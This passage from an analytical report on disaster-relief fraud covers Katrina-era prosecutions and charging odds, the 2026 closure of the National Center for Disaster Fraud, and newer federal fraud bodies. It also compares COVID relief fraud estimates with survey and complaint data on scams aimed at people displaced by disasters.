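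The Hurricane Katrina Fraud Task Force planned to charge people quickly, even over small sums, and to publicise the cases as a warning. *A Progress Report to the Attorney General* (2005) covers the task force's first six weeks, in which prosecutors charged 36 people in 17 cases. One was a man in Portland, Oregon, who had allegedly received a $2,000 cheque for damage to a property in Louisiana.

The Hurricane Katrina Fraud Task Force's *First Year Report to the Attorney General* (2006) puts the number of people charged at more than 400. The number had reached 907 by October 2008, according to the Department of Justice's *More Than 900 Defendants Charged with Disaster-Related Fraud* (2008), and prosecutors were by then using a new law that raised the penalties for this kind of fraud. The task force's *Fifth Anniversary Report to the Attorney General* (2010) gives a total of 1,360 people in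 47 districts, half of all federal districts. The pace then dropped, and the total at the end of the 2011 fiscal year was 1,439, only 79 more than a year earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Disaster Fraud Task Force Report Released*.

Most of these people had allegedly lied to get emergency aid from FEMA or the American Red Cross. The largest group came from a Red Cross call centre in Bakersfield, California, where temporary workers and their friends obtained false claim information and used it to collect money at Western Union branches. By September 2006, prosecutors had charged 72 people there, about one in six of the national total, and 64 of them had pleaded guilty.

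Identity theft took more work. A man in Washington, DC, gathered lawyers' personal details from a legal directory and other people's from public databases and a former job. He applied to FEMA in their names, using addresses he had found online or invented. FEMA sent 38 cheques to motels where he was staying and to private mailboxes he had rented with false identification. He forged the signatures and deposited them in accounts he had opened in other people's names. A court sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison.

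There were fewer charity scams, but they were quick. A Florida man who claimed to be flying medical supplies to Louisiana raised almost $40,000 in two days from 48 donors around the world. Two brothers in Texas registered a fake Salvation Army website less than a week after the storm and collected more than $48,000. To open payment accounts under other people's names, they pasted those names over their own on copies of their bank statements.

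The task force also prosecuted corruption. Two contract employees of the Army Corps of Engineers each agreed to take about $299,000 from a gravel supplier in return for inside information on a levee project worth more than $15 million.

Sentences varied widely. The longest federal one was 43 years, for a woman who had stolen $80,000 from FEMA, but 34 of those years were mandatory minimums for threatening a witness, drugs, guns and aggravated identity theft. In a local prosecution, a New Orleans judge gave 60 years to a former Alabama legislator who had taken about $240,000 from six families in a scheme involving modular homes. Courts often gave probation and a repayment order to people with no criminal record. One of the tests of AI's effect was that prosecutors should start charging people with no record of this kind of crime, but they were already doing so after Katrina. First-time offenders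 after the next hurricane would be evidence for an AI effect only if they made up a larger share than they did in 2005, and the task force's reports do not give the 2005 share.

The task force concluded from its first year of cases that disaster fraud comes in overlapping cycles. Charity scams start at or just before landfall and last four to six weeks. False claims for emergency aid start within a day or two of the disaster and can go on for months. Fraud over rebuilding contracts and insurance begins once people hear that recovery money is available. This timeline is based on investigators' experience rather than a count of offences by date, but they had seen thousands of tips and so had a good view of the early weeks, which studies of arrest dates cover badly.

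### The odds of facing charges

GAO's sample of Katrina payments gives a rough idea of a false claimant's risk of being charged. If 16% of 2.6 million payments were improper, FEMA made about 410,000 improper payments, or 285 for each of the 1,439 people federal prosecutors charged. The ratio is about 220 at one end of GAO's confidence interval and 380 at the other. FEMA improperly paid out roughly $700,000 for each person charged.

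An offender's chance of facing charges was probably higher than one in 285, because many of the bad payments were honest mistakes and many offenders collected more than one. If half of the bad payments were fraudulent and each offender received two, there were about 100,000 offenders, and about 1.4% of them faced federal charges. Other errors make the chance look higher than it was. GAO's checks missed stolen identities and undamaged homes, its sample stopped in February 2006, and the 1,439 defendants include corrupt contractors, people who cheated only the Red Cross, and people charged with fraud after Hurricane Wilma, which struck in October 2005.

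In the formula given earlier, an attempt pays when p × G > c + q × L. For a false telephone claim after Katrina, the chance of success p was high, the cost c was almost nothing and the first gain G was $2,000. With q at 1.4%, the claim was worth making unless the offender put the loss from getting caught, L, above about $143,000. Someone with a career and a clean record might well put it that high, but someone with less to lose might not.

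Few claimants could have known the odds, which is one reason to publicise arrests. The ratio also averages over very different claimants. A woman in Alabama who filed 28 claims left investigators far more evidence than someone who filed one. It covers only benefit fraud, and nobody can calculate the same ratio for fake charities or contractors because no auditor has sampled donations or repair deposits.

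The ratio also cannot show whether prosecution deterred anyone. The task force thought it had, because recipients had returned $18.2 million to FEMA and the Red Cross within a year. That is weak evidence, since FEMA was asking people to return overpayments at the time, and honest people return money they find they were not owed. The amount returned was also less than 2% of the $1 billion that GAO estimated FEMA had paid improperly.

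### The National Center for Disaster Fraud

The task force ran a command centre in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, outside the worst of the damage. In early 2008 it became the National Center for Disaster Fraud and began to handle disasters nationwide, according to its slides. The Justice Department funded it through an agreement with Louisiana State University.

There was one centre because disaster fraud affects many programmes at once. In its 2006 advice for future disasters, the task force warned that a single hotline would work only if its operators could refer complaints to every agency involved. According to the Department of Justice's *Mission* page for the centre, staff took complaints day and night. Investigators reviewed them, passed them to the right federal, state or local agency, and looked for schemes that crossed state lines. They also checked that two agencies were not unknowingly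 pursuing the same suspect, which police call *deconfliction*. In 2010 the centre had 24 call operators but only one fraud analyst of its own for about 200 complaints a week, though other agencies lent it staff.

The National Center for Disaster Fraud had handled about 39,000 complaints by September 2010. By October 2016 it had handled 68,000 from more than 40 disasters and referred more than 50,000 of them to law enforcement (Insurance Journal, 2016). A Department of Justice web page from January 2019 gives a total of 92,000. The notice of closure gives more than a million, so around nine-tenths of the complaints must have arrived in the last seven years, most of them presumably about pandemic relief. An archived Department of Justice page, *About The National Center for Disaster Fraud*, still gives "over 220,000". That figure may be out of date, or the two totals may count different things.

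The Department of Justice's *Closing the National Center for Disaster Fraud* (2026) explains the decision. In a 2023 review, the department's Criminal Division had concluded that taking complaints centrally was no longer the most effective way to pursue disaster fraud. Many partner agencies had their own hotlines, and better data analysis let investigators find fraud at scale, especially the large, multi-district schemes to which the department gave top priority. Closing the centre would save more than $600,000 a year.

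The argument about data is sound for benefit fraud, because an agency can find duplicate claims and claims for vacant lots by checking other records, without public tips. It is much weaker for scams on survivors and donors. No government database records the deposit a homeowner hands to a fake roofer, so the victim's complaint may be the only trace of the crime. The saving is also small, equal to 300 of FEMA's $2,000 Katrina payments a year. But the department did not publish how many prosecutions began with the centre's referrals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre was worth its cost.

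Survivors now have to work out which agency to call. The Department of Justice's *National Center for Disaster Fraud (NCDF)* page directs them to "the agency with the expertise to address your fraud tip", and lists the FBI, the FTC, the Postal Inspection Service, four inspectors general, the department's antitrust and health-care fraud units, local police and state attorneys general. GOHSEP's *Be Alert to Fraud After a Disaster* (2026), a notice from Louisiana's emergency office after Tropical Storm Arthur in June 2026, gives simpler directions. It sends people to FEMA's fraud branch if someone has applied for aid in their name, to the police or the state attorney general if they have lost money to a scam, and to the FTC about identity theft. The telephone operation at Louisiana State University still operates under another name and answers hotlines for more than ten federal agencies, according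 to GAO.

The closure will also make a forecast harder to check. The centre's staff recorded which disaster each complaint concerned, and other federal complaint systems usually don't. So after a hurricane in 2027, there will be no national count of disaster complaints to compare with those from earlier storms.

### The federal bodies of 2026

The Department of Justice's *Creation of the National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026), a memo of 7 April from the acting attorney general, sets out the new division's work. The division's core mission is to prosecute people who steal or misuse taxpayers' money. It took control of the department's criminal tax section, its health-care fraud unit and its unit for market, government and consumer fraud, and every US Attorney had to assign it a prosecutor.

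The division's remit has since become broader on paper. Its head, McDonald (2026), described the mission in the August memo *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities* as prosecuting fraud "no matter its size or complexity". The law firm A&O Shearman's *DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division Announces Enforcement Priorities* (2026) quotes a stated mission that also covers fraud on private citizens. Mayer Brown's *DOJ Launches the National Fraud Detection Center* (2026) reports that the priorities include disaster relief only as one of several benefit programmes to protect, alongside student loans and veterans' benefits. A rule of 18 August gave the division authority over criminal fraud generally, most of which it shares with the Criminal Division. The division could therefore prosecute a fake hurricane charity, but its stated priorities give it little reason to look for one.

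On 24 August the Department of Justice launched the National Fraud Detection Center, where analysts from many agencies look for people who defraud more than one federal programme. *Department of Justice Announces Launch of National Fraud Detection Center* (2026), a release from the Small Business Administration's inspector general (SBA OIG), lists that office and the Homeland Security inspector general among the founding members. After Katrina, FEMA kept paying rent for a property that a Small Business Administration inspector had found did not exist. Sharing records would help with cases like that, but the centre's job is to generate criminal leads, which usually means acting after the money has gone. The founding members do not include the FTC or the Postal Inspection Service, which both deal with scams on individuals and belonged to the Katrina task force.

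Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (Federal Register, 2026), addresses scams on individuals but does not mention disasters. President Trump signed it on 6 March 2026. The order concentrates on criminal organisations abroad. It calls for a plan to dismantle their scam centres, directs the attorney general to prioritise online fraud cases, and threatens sanctions and visa limits on countries that tolerate the schemes. It also asks for a proposal to repay victims from seized money.

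The closest recent equivalent to the Katrina task force is the federal one set up after the 2025 Los Angeles fires to investigate and prosecute fire-related crimes, including scams. GAO mentions it but doesn't say how many people it has charged.

| Body | Protects relief programmes | Protects survivors and donors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Center for Disaster Fraud, 2005 to March 2026 | Yes | Yes |
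| Los Angeles fires task force, 2025 | Possibly | Yes, for one disaster |
| Executive Order 14390, March 2026 | Not directly | Yes, mainly against groups abroad |
| National Fraud Enforcement Division, April 2026 | Yes, its main purpose | Has the authority, but it is not the focus |
| National Fraud Detection Center, August 2026 | Yes | No |

### Why scams on survivors rarely lead to charges

Some disaster scammers go to prison. GAO's examples include a contractor who signed more than 38 contracts in Sarasota County, Florida, after Hurricane Ian. He took over $100,000 in deposits, never started the work and was sentenced to five years. Another man posed as an insurance adjuster after Hurricane Michael, sent forged documents to a church's insurer and diverted most of a multimillion-dollar payout. He was sentenced to almost 20 years. Both men dealt directly with their victims and used names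 that investigators could trace.

In another of GAO's cases, scammers copied a state's emergency website and added a donation link. Some versions included an AI-generated image of the US vice president. The state attorney general's office got the sites taken down, but the scheme had started overseas and GAO reports no charges. GAO chose the cases as illustrations rather than as a sample, but they fit what officials told it about the barriers to prosecution.

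Of the problems in enforcement, synthetic media probably worsens that of small losses the most. Prosecutors have limited staff, and an official in one attorney general's office said that investigating can cost more than the victim lost. When personalized messages cost a cent each, taking $50 from each of 2,000 donors becomes as practical as taking a total of $100,000 from a few homeowners, but no single donor's complaint justifies an investigation. The complaints together would justify one, but only if a single agency receives enough of them to notice the pattern.

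Justice Department officials told GAO that identifying the scammer is one of the biggest difficulties. Some scammers work from foreign call centres, and state officials said that they lacked the experience to pursue such groups or could not extradite them. Federal officials added that false online profiles and synthetic identities (invented people, often built partly from real data) make offenders even harder to identify. AI makes such profiles easier to create and gives someone abroad fluent English and a local accent, so it most helps the offenders whom prosecutors already struggle most to reach.

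Many complaints are second-hand or contain no contact details. AI can make this problem worse, because a victim who spoke to a cloned voice cannot describe the scammer's real one, and a donor who gives $25 to a convincing appeal may never learn that it was fake. But a text message or website leaves a record, which a stranger at the door does not. Victims also stay silent out of shame or because they doubt that reporting will help. They might be less embarrassed to admit falling for a scam that would have fooled anyone, but GAO did not test that.

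City, county, state and federal bodies answer to different leaders, and officials said that after a disaster they sometimes duplicate one another's work in their eagerness to help. This overlap has little to do with AI. Federal and state officials also said that disaster scam cases often end in administrative or civil proceedings in local courts rather than in criminal trials.

Fast electronic payments make enforcement harder because the money may be gone before anyone complains. AI does not speed up a transfer, but it can help an offender open the account that receives it. In 2005, the Texas brothers opened such payment accounts by pasting names onto bank statements. They still had to link the accounts to their own banks, and they lost access to the payment accounts once people reported the fraud. They were convicted two years later.

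## Fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020 governments had to choose, as FEMA had after Katrina, between paying quickly and checking claims first. The United States provided about $1.2 trillion in loans and grants to small businesses and roughly $900 billion in unemployment benefits. Nearly all of this money went out before generative AI was widely available. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than a year after the emergency unemployment programmes had ended. The pandemic therefore gives a good idea of what offenders could do in a crisis with stolen data and ordinary software. It also lasted long enough for researchers to test whether a crisis increases scams against the public or mostly changes their theme.

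### Estimates of relief fraud

States run unemployment insurance in the United States, and in 2020 Congress added four emergency programmes to it. GAO estimates in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion from the whole system between April 2020 and May 2023. GAO reports that the states had found $55.8 billion in overpayments but classed only $5.3 billion of that as fraud. Its estimate is roughly 20 to 25 times the fraud the states had identified.

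GAO made its estimate by sampling payments and using a statistical model to fill in what the samples did not show. The Department of Labor, which oversees the state programmes, replied that the model "likely overestimates" the fraud and objected to the sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The department did not dispute that fraud was rampant at the start.

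An earlier GAO report put the fraud at over $60 billion. GAO took the low end of the Labor Department's range for the fraud rate in ordinary unemployment insurance in 2021 and applied it to all the payments. It warned readers to treat the result with caution. The method assumes that the emergency programmes had the same rate of fraud as the ordinary one, which is unlikely because one emergency programme paid self-employed people, for whom states had no employer records to check.

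The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran two large loan programs. It made Economic Injury Disaster Loans itself, as it already did after hurricanes and floods. Banks made the Paycheck Protection Program loans, which the government forgave if the business kept paying its staff. In *Fraud Landscape* (2023), the SBA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) estimated that over $200 billion of this money had gone to potentially fraudulent claimants. The SBA published its own estimate of $36 billion the same day, according to Accounting Today's *Fraudulent COVID aid from the SBA*.

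| Money | Estimated fraud | Share of money paid | Who made the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment insurance | $100 billion to $135 billion | 11% to 15% | GAO |
| Small-business loans and grants | Over $200 billion, "potentially" fraudulent | At least 17% | SBA's inspector general |
| Small-business loans and grants | $36 billion, "likely" fraud | About 3% | SBA |

The two SBA figures differ largely because one counts potential fraud and the other counts likely fraud. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the inspector general's signs of possible fraud included warning codes that the SBA or outside parties had placed on a loan, hotline complaints, defaults, borrowers who never applied to have a Paycheck Protection loan forgiven, and phone numbers or bank accounts that many applications shared. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but many honest businesses failed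 in 2020 and defaulted, and some small borrowers must have found the forgiveness forms too difficult to complete.

The agency's $36 billion looks too low, though. It implies a fraud rate about a quarter of the one GAO estimated for unemployment insurance, in programmes whose early controls the agency itself admits were weak. By June 2023 investigators and banks had also seized or returned nearly $30 billion of the money, according to SBA OIG. If only $36 billion had ever gone astray, the government would have got most of it back, which has not happened in any comparable programme. (The comparison is rough, because honest borrowers may have returned some of the $30 billion, and the agency may not have counted money it had already recovered.)

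The inspector general's total covers two loan programs with very different rates of suspected fraud. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the total includes more than $136 billion in disaster loans and $64 billion in Paycheck Protection loans. The Paycheck Protection Program was roughly twice as big, so the suspected fraud rate was about four times as high in the disaster loans. Part of the difference may be because banks often made Paycheck Protection loans to customers they already knew, while the SBA mostly made disaster loans to strangers.

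### Missing checks

SBA OIG blames the fraud on the rush to pay, in which SBA "weakened or removed" the controls that would have kept fraudsters out. SBA dropped its rule that two employees must approve each disaster loan. Until the end of 2020, Congress barred it from asking disaster loan applicants for tax records. Banks could accept borrowers' own statements about their payroll. In unemployment insurance, self-employed people at first certified their own eligibility without having to prove that they had worked.

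The timing fits this explanation. In *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023), the SBA says that 86% of the likely fraud began in the first nine months, after early missteps had weakened its defences, and credits later controls for the improvement. But much of the money also went out in those nine months, so fraud would have been concentrated then even if the controls had never changed.

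Michael Horowitz, who chaired the federal committee overseeing pandemic spending, told ABC News that officials had decided speed was the key, and that this "was the wrong choice". Some of the missing checks may not have taken long. According to Reuters' *US says stolen COVID relief funds seized so far top $1.4 billion*, the government probably awarded about $5.4 billion to people with questionable Social Security numbers. A computer can compare a number with official records in seconds. FEMA had left out the same kind of check for phone applicants in 2005.

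GAO's estimate for Katrina, which includes honest mistakes, was 10% to 22%. The two relief efforts, 15 years apart and with many of the same gaps, therefore lost money at broadly the same rate.

### Stolen identities and organised groups

The pandemic programmes required so little proof of identity or loss that a name and Social Security number were often enough to make a claim. Years of data breaches had made lists of these cheap, and offenders could file a new claim for each name on a list. The Labor Department's inspector general found that claimants had used the Social Security numbers of 205,766 dead people, according to The Blaze's *Up to $135 billion in COVID-era unemployment benefits stolen by fraudsters*.

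Some offenders worked from abroad. Abidemi Rufai, a Nigerian state official, used stolen American identities to take more than $350,000 from Washington State's unemployment agency. He filed the claims under slight variations of one e-mail address, which the agency's system treated as belonging to different people. An American court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2022. He did not need to fake a face or voice because the agency did not check claimants' faces or voices.

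Groups in the United States did the same. A federal sweep in August 2023 led to charges against 371 people over $836 million in alleged fraud, according to the Justice Department. Ingram's reports in *Justice Department Enforcement Action Combats $836M In Alleged COVID-19 Fraud* that 63 of the defendants had alleged links to violent crime, and that prosecutors accused gang members of spending relief money on a murder for hire. SBA OIG's *Fall 2023 Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) describes a $20 million ring that included a tax preparer, who could have helped the group produce plausible business paperwork.

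Offenders in other countries used similar methods. Levi and Smith (2021), in *Fraud and its relationship to pandemics and economic crises*, describe a man in Western Sydney who allegedly invented 53 identities and made 65 claims for bushfire and unemployment payments. In Britain, fraudsters found empty business premises, set up a company, and claimed grants with false leases, utility bills and bank statements. AI has since made such documents much cheaper to forge, but the British offenders succeeded without it, and most American programmes in 2020 required too little paperwork for better forgeries to help much.

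### The COVID-19 Fraud Enforcement Task Force

Attorney General Merrick Garland set up the COVID-19 Fraud Enforcement Task Force in May 2021, about a year after most of the theft had begun. By April 2024 its member agencies had charged more than 3,500 people and seized or forfeited over $1.4 billion, according to the Justice Department's *COVID-19 Fraud Enforcement Task Force Releases 2024 Report* (2024). They had also won more than 400 civil settlements and judgments, worth over $100 million. The criminal cases covered losses of more than $2 billion, according to the health department inspector general's notice of the same report.

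These numbers are large for prosecutors but small compared with the losses. Adding the two SBA figures to GAO's range for unemployment insurance gives a total of $136 billion to $335 billion. The $1.4 billion is 0.4% to 1% of that total, and the charged cases cover 0.6% to 1.5%. The government lost $39 million to $96 million for each person charged, compared with about $700,000 in improper payments per person charged after Katrina.

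The comparison with Katrina overstates how much safer the pandemic was for thieves, because pandemic thefts were larger. The average defendant accounted for nearly $600,000. If every offender had taken that much, about 1% would have been charged, close to the rough estimate of 1.4% for Katrina. Most surely took far less, and prosecutors pick the larger cases, so a small offender's chance of being charged was below 1%. The possible gain (G in the earlier formula) was at least ten times FEMA's $2,000, while q probably fell.

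These figures leave out state prosecutions and anything after April 2024, but they would have to be far larger to change the conclusion. By May 2023, SBA OIG had more than 90,000 actionable leads and had obtained 1,011 indictments, about one for every 90 leads. The states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments, around 1% of GAO's estimate. The largest recovery by far was the nearly $30 billion returned to the SBA with help from banks and the Secret Service. Much of that money was presumably still in accounts when someone noticed the fraud.

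### Reported scams in Britain

Some of the most useful evidence on scams against individuals comes from the United Kingdom, where victims could report fraud to a national centre called Action Fraud. In *Empty Streets, Busy Internet*, Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2021) used a freedom of information request to get the centre's monthly counts of reports from April 2017 to July 2020. They fitted a statistical model to the counts up to March 2020, when the first lockdown began, and used it to forecast the next four months.

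This ARIMA model predicts a series from its own past values and gives a range in which the true count should fall 95% of the time if nothing has changed. A count above the range is evidence of a surge.

| Reports to Action Fraud | What happened in 2020, compared with the predicted range |
| --- | --- |
| All fraud | Above the range in May and June, back inside it in July |
| All cybercrime, such as hacking and viruses | Above it from March to May, back inside it in June |
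| Online shopping and auction fraud | Far above it in spring, lower in June and July but still above |
| Dating fraud | Jumped after lockdown, then returned to its earlier, gentler rise |
| Ticket fraud | Below it from April to July, and close to zero |
| Door-to-door fraud | Inside it, continuing an earlier decline |

The surge was real but short, and it fell almost entirely on individuals. Reports from organisations stayed within the predicted range, except for online shopping fraud. Ticket fraud is an online crime, but it collapsed because people stopped buying tickets. This strongly supports routine activity theory, since offenders had the same tools as before and lost only their targets. Online shopping fraud closely followed the value of internet sales, so the risk per purchase may hardly have changed.

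Fraud reports may also rise because people become more willing to report fraud. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Vulnerability and fraud* for the United States, where complaints rose as the virus spread. They used Google search data to measure public awareness and concluded that greater vulnerability explained the rise better than greater willingness to complain. Searches are a crude measure of that willingness, but no better one seems to exist.

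Four months is too short to show whether the increase lasted. Buil-Gil, Zeng and Kemp (2021), in *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high*, used 74 months of police data from Northern Ireland, from April 2015 to May 2021, a period with three lockdowns. Their method, interrupted time-series analysis, fits a line that can jump and change slope at each lockdown. For a single lockdown, and leaving out the term for the season, the equation is

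Y = a + bT + cD + dP + e

Y is the number of crimes in a month, and T counts the months from the start of the data. D is 0 before the lockdown and 1 after it, so c is the immediate change in the number of crimes. P counts the months since the lockdown, so d is the change in slope. The error term, e, is the difference between the actual number of crimes and the number on the fitted line. Dropping the D and P terms gives the trend as it would have been without the lockdown, and the gap between that trend and the fitted line is the lockdown's estimated effect.

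Burglary, theft and other offline crimes mostly fell and then returned to their old levels. Online fraud and cybercrime rose and were still above their pre-pandemic levels when the data ended. Buil-Gil and colleagues thought the pandemic had probably sped up a rise that was already under way.

Later work suggests that the increase was temporary. In *The impact of COVID-19 lockdown on fraud in the UK*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that recorded fraud rose by 28.5% after the lockdown began, while traditional property crime fell by 28.1%. Fraud then gradually returned to near its earlier level as restrictions ended, with no significant change in its long-term trend. Buil-Gil worked on both this study and the Northern Irish one. The two most likely disagree because the Northern Irish data ended within weeks of the last stay-at-home order, before much of a decline could appear.

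Chen and colleagues also found that stricter restrictions coincided with larger rises in most kinds of online fraud. This limits how well the British results apply to a hurricane, which does not keep a whole country at home and online for months. The 28.5% figure is probably a rough upper limit on how much a regional disaster could change national fraud figures, and it may be far too high.

### New fraud or a new theme

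British fraud totals rose, so COVID fraud cannot simply have replaced other fraud. But much of what people called COVID fraud seems to have been old fraud with new wording. Levi and Smith framed this as a question of "excess scams", by analogy with epidemiologists' excess deaths. They thought it was too early to answer, but their report contains figures that allow a rough estimate.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 coronavirus-related incidents in the year to August 2020, 28% of its caseload, which implies a total of about 715. It had handled 658 incidents in 2019 and an average of about 600 a year over the previous three years. The total therefore rose by about 55 to 115, while coronavirus-related incidents rose from zero to 200. On these figures, between a quarter and a little over half of the coronavirus incidents were additional, and the rest replaced incidents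 that would have happened anyway. This estimate assumes that the caseload would otherwise have stayed flat. The proportion may not hold for consumer scams, because the centre handles cyber attacks, many of them on organisations.

Payment fraud shows less of a rise. In the first half of 2020, British losses to unauthorised payments fell by 8%, to £374.3 million. Losses to scams in which victims were tricked into sending the money themselves stayed at £207.8 million, although the number of cases rose by 15%. Among these scams, cases in which the caller posed as the police or a bank rose by 94%, to 8,222. Offenders were changing their stories and contacting more people, but did not take more money overall.

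COVID-19 scams were also a small share of reported scams in Australia. Between January and November 2020, the national reporting service, Scamwatch, received 4,850 reports that mentioned COVID-19, or 3.3% of all its reports. Losses in these reports totaled A$5.8 million. Even if Scamwatch would have received none of them without the pandemic, they would have raised its total number of reports by less than 4%.

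It is less clear who committed the extra fraud. Kemp and colleagues thought the increase more likely came from existing offenders working harder than from new ones joining, partly because the numbers fell back so soon. That argument is weak on its own, because newcomers can also leave when an opportunity closes. The research they cite on underground markets supports them better. Vu and colleagues found that trade in those markets grew during the pandemic while the users and the kinds of transaction stayed much the same. Lockdown also stopped some offenders. British police noticed fewer calls from fake Microsoft engineers after call centres sent their staff home, because rogue employees had been making those calls.

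American estimates of relief fraud are hundreds of times larger than any of the consumer figures, and displacement does not reduce the government's losses, so most of the extra money lost to fraud in the pandemic came from public programmes.

### Earlier crises

Levi and Smith looked for the same pattern in the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and found surprisingly little evidence of it. The main histories of the 1918 flu do not discuss fraud. Newspapers of the time reported a few cases, such as that of a Chicago woman known as "Slick Julia", who registered as a home nurse without qualifications and robbed her patients. Sellers also made bold claims for ointments and onions, but the law then tolerated most such claims. During the 2009 swine flu, American regulators sent warning letters about more than 140 products, including a "Photon Genie" whose energy waves supposedly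 destroyed the virus.

Earlier pandemics have less recorded fraud partly because nobody was counting it. But governments also paid out far less in those pandemics, and only during the most recent of them could a false offer reach millions of people over the internet. The government programmes of 2020 were more of a change than the virus was.

Any effect of a financial crisis on recorded fraud takes longer to appear. In Australia, police recorded 438 fraud offences per 100,000 people in 2008–09, the worst year of the global financial crisis. The rate fell to 390 two years later, then rose to 571 by 2015–16. Levi and Smith attribute the delay to the time cases take to be processed and to the effect of hardship on people's motives, though a rise that peaks seven years after a crisis could have many other causes. They also found no evidence that the crisis had much effect on the overall level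 of fraud in Australia, Britain or the United States.

Their conclusion about 2020 shows how long it takes to count fraud losses. Nine months into the pandemic, they were surprised that identified losses to stimulus fraud and scams came to millions rather than billions, although British auditors had already warned that one loan scheme could lose £15 billion to £26 billion to fraud, organised crime or default. The American estimates of $100 billion or more appeared over two years later.

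### A survey of American consumers

Complaint records cover only people who complain, so for *COVID-19 Frauds*, Kennedy, Rorie and Benson (2021) surveyed 2,232 American adults in July 2020. They used an online panel with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents saw a list of six products and four services, almost all of them fraudulent. The products included a drink or mineral said to cure COVID-19 and a vaccine, though none existed yet. The services included paid help with getting a stimulus cheque.

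Of the sample, 25.3% said they had bought at least one item, and 42.5% thought they had been or might have been a target. Buyers spent an average of $444. Their most common reason for buying was fear of catching the virus (32.2%), followed by trust in the seller.

Kennedy and colleagues found that habits such as answering advertisements and buying from telemarketers were stronger predictors of who felt targeted, while low self-control, measured by questions about acting on impulse, was a stronger predictor of who bought. People who had been victims of fraud before the pandemic were also more likely to buy. This suggests that many COVID scams reached the same people as ordinary scams, although the survey has no pre-pandemic figures for comparison. Another American survey, by Hawdon and colleagues, had an earlier sample and found little change in cybercrime victimisation, but the periods it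 asked about overlapped.

The 25.3% figure is hard to believe. If a quarter of the roughly 258 million adults in the United States had spent $444 each, the total would have been about $29 billion in six months. The FTC's estimate of consumer losses to COVID fraud was $77 million after four months and $372 million after a year. Most victims never complain, but under-reporting would have to be extreme to explain the difference. Nearly half of the respondents who said their purchase had turned out to be fake also said they were satisfied with everything they had bought, so some of them were probably not reading the questions.

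## What survivors report: surveys and complaint records

Nobody has counted the scams that follow hurricanes, floods and fires in the United States, but two sources provide partial data. The Census Bureau asked people displaced by disasters whether they had received suspicious offers. By its figures, about two million people a year receive at least one. The National Center for Disaster Fraud, which collected complaints until it closed in March 2026, referred only about 2,500 complaints of possible scams to other agencies over two years.

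### The Household Pulse Survey

The Census Bureau started the Household Pulse Survey in April 2020 to track the effects of the pandemic. It invited randomly chosen households to fill in a 20-minute online questionnaire and published the results quickly. It labelled the results experimental, meaning they might not meet all its usual standards, according to the bureau's *About the Household Pulse Survey*.

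In December 2022 the bureau added questions about disasters, which Paul, Galasso and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *A predictive model for household displacement duration after disasters*. Respondents said whether a natural disaster had displaced them from their home in the past year. Those who said yes rated how much they had experienced several problems in the first month afterwards, including food shortages, fear of crime and "offers that seemed like a scam". The possible answers were "not at all", "a little", "some" and "a lot".

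Between December 2022 and October 2023, the bureau asked 826,941 respondents these questions in 12 separate samples. Rumbach and McTarnaghan (2023), in *More than 3 million Americans were displaced by a disaster*, report that 1.2% to 1.7% of respondents had left home because of a disaster, representing an average of 3.1 million people. About half of those displaced reported "some" or "a lot" of scam-like offers.

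GAO used a later survey round, from 25 June to 22 July 2024. It estimates that 61.5% to 77.3% of displaced adults, or 1.9 million to 2.7 million people, received a possible scam offer within a month of the disaster, and that 26.3% to 34.9% received none.

The apparent rise from about half to about 69% probably comes from counting different answers. GAO's two groups add up to everyone who answered, so its higher figure seems to include people who answered "a little", whom Rumbach and McTarnaghan left out. In the earlier rounds, 17% to 29% of displaced people answered "a little" to the question about food. If a similar share did so for scams in 2024, then 40% to 52% answered "some" or "a lot", much the same as before.

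Older people do not seem to get more of these offers. *Uprooted in Later Life* (Tipaldo, Goongoon and colleagues) combined 11 survey rounds from September 2023 to September 2024 and found that 70.3% of displaced people aged 65 and over had received one (confidence interval 65.7% to 74.4%). Those with household incomes under $35,000 were more likely to report offers.

### How far to trust the survey

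The Census Bureau invited 1,058,879 households to the 2024 round and got 70,429 responses, a weighted response rate of 6.5%, according to its *Phase 4.1 Cycle 07 Household Pulse Survey* (2024). The bureau weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, but it can't correct for differences it doesn't measure. Tipaldo and colleagues note that people without electricity after a disaster may be less likely to respond, so the survey may undercount displacement. The share reporting scams could be too high or too low. The invitations came by e-mail and text message, and people who had recently received several fraudulent texts might well have deleted them.

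The number of displaced people in any one round is also small. Across the 19 rounds that Paul and colleagues analysed, about 1% of responding households had left home because of a disaster, which suggests about 700 in the mid-2024 round. GAO's margins of error are also a little odd. When everyone falls into one of two groups, both shares should have the same margin, but GAO gives 7.9 percentage points for people who had offers and 4.3 for people who had none. GAO worked from the bureau's published totals and standard errors, which may explain the mismatch. The wider range is safer to use, though GAO's *After A Disaster, Survivors May Get Hit Again By Scammers* (2026), a blog post for the public, gives only its upper end, "as many as 77%".

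Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a disaster or as displacement, as Elizabeth Fussell, a population researcher at Brown University, pointed out in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Disasters forced 2.5 million Americans from their homes in 2023* (2024). Someone might count a single day away from home, and other experts thought a respondent might tick "fire" after an ordinary house fire. Scientific American reports that the survey found displaced people in every state in 2022, including 29 states that had no major disaster involving FEMA, so some of the people counted had no federal relief money for a scammer to pursue.

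On the other hand, the survey leaves out most people affected by disasters, because only displaced people answered the question about scams. Homeowners who stay in a damaged house are obvious targets for dishonest contractors, but the figures exclude them, along with donors. How many people the survey misses depends on how "affected" is defined. In Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* (2026), 22% of registered voters said that a disaster or extreme weather, including extreme heat, had affected their household in the past year. In Verasight's *Two-thirds have never been personally hit by a major natural disaster* (2026), only 3% of adults said that a major disaster had affected them personally in the past year, which is still about twice the share who had to leave home.

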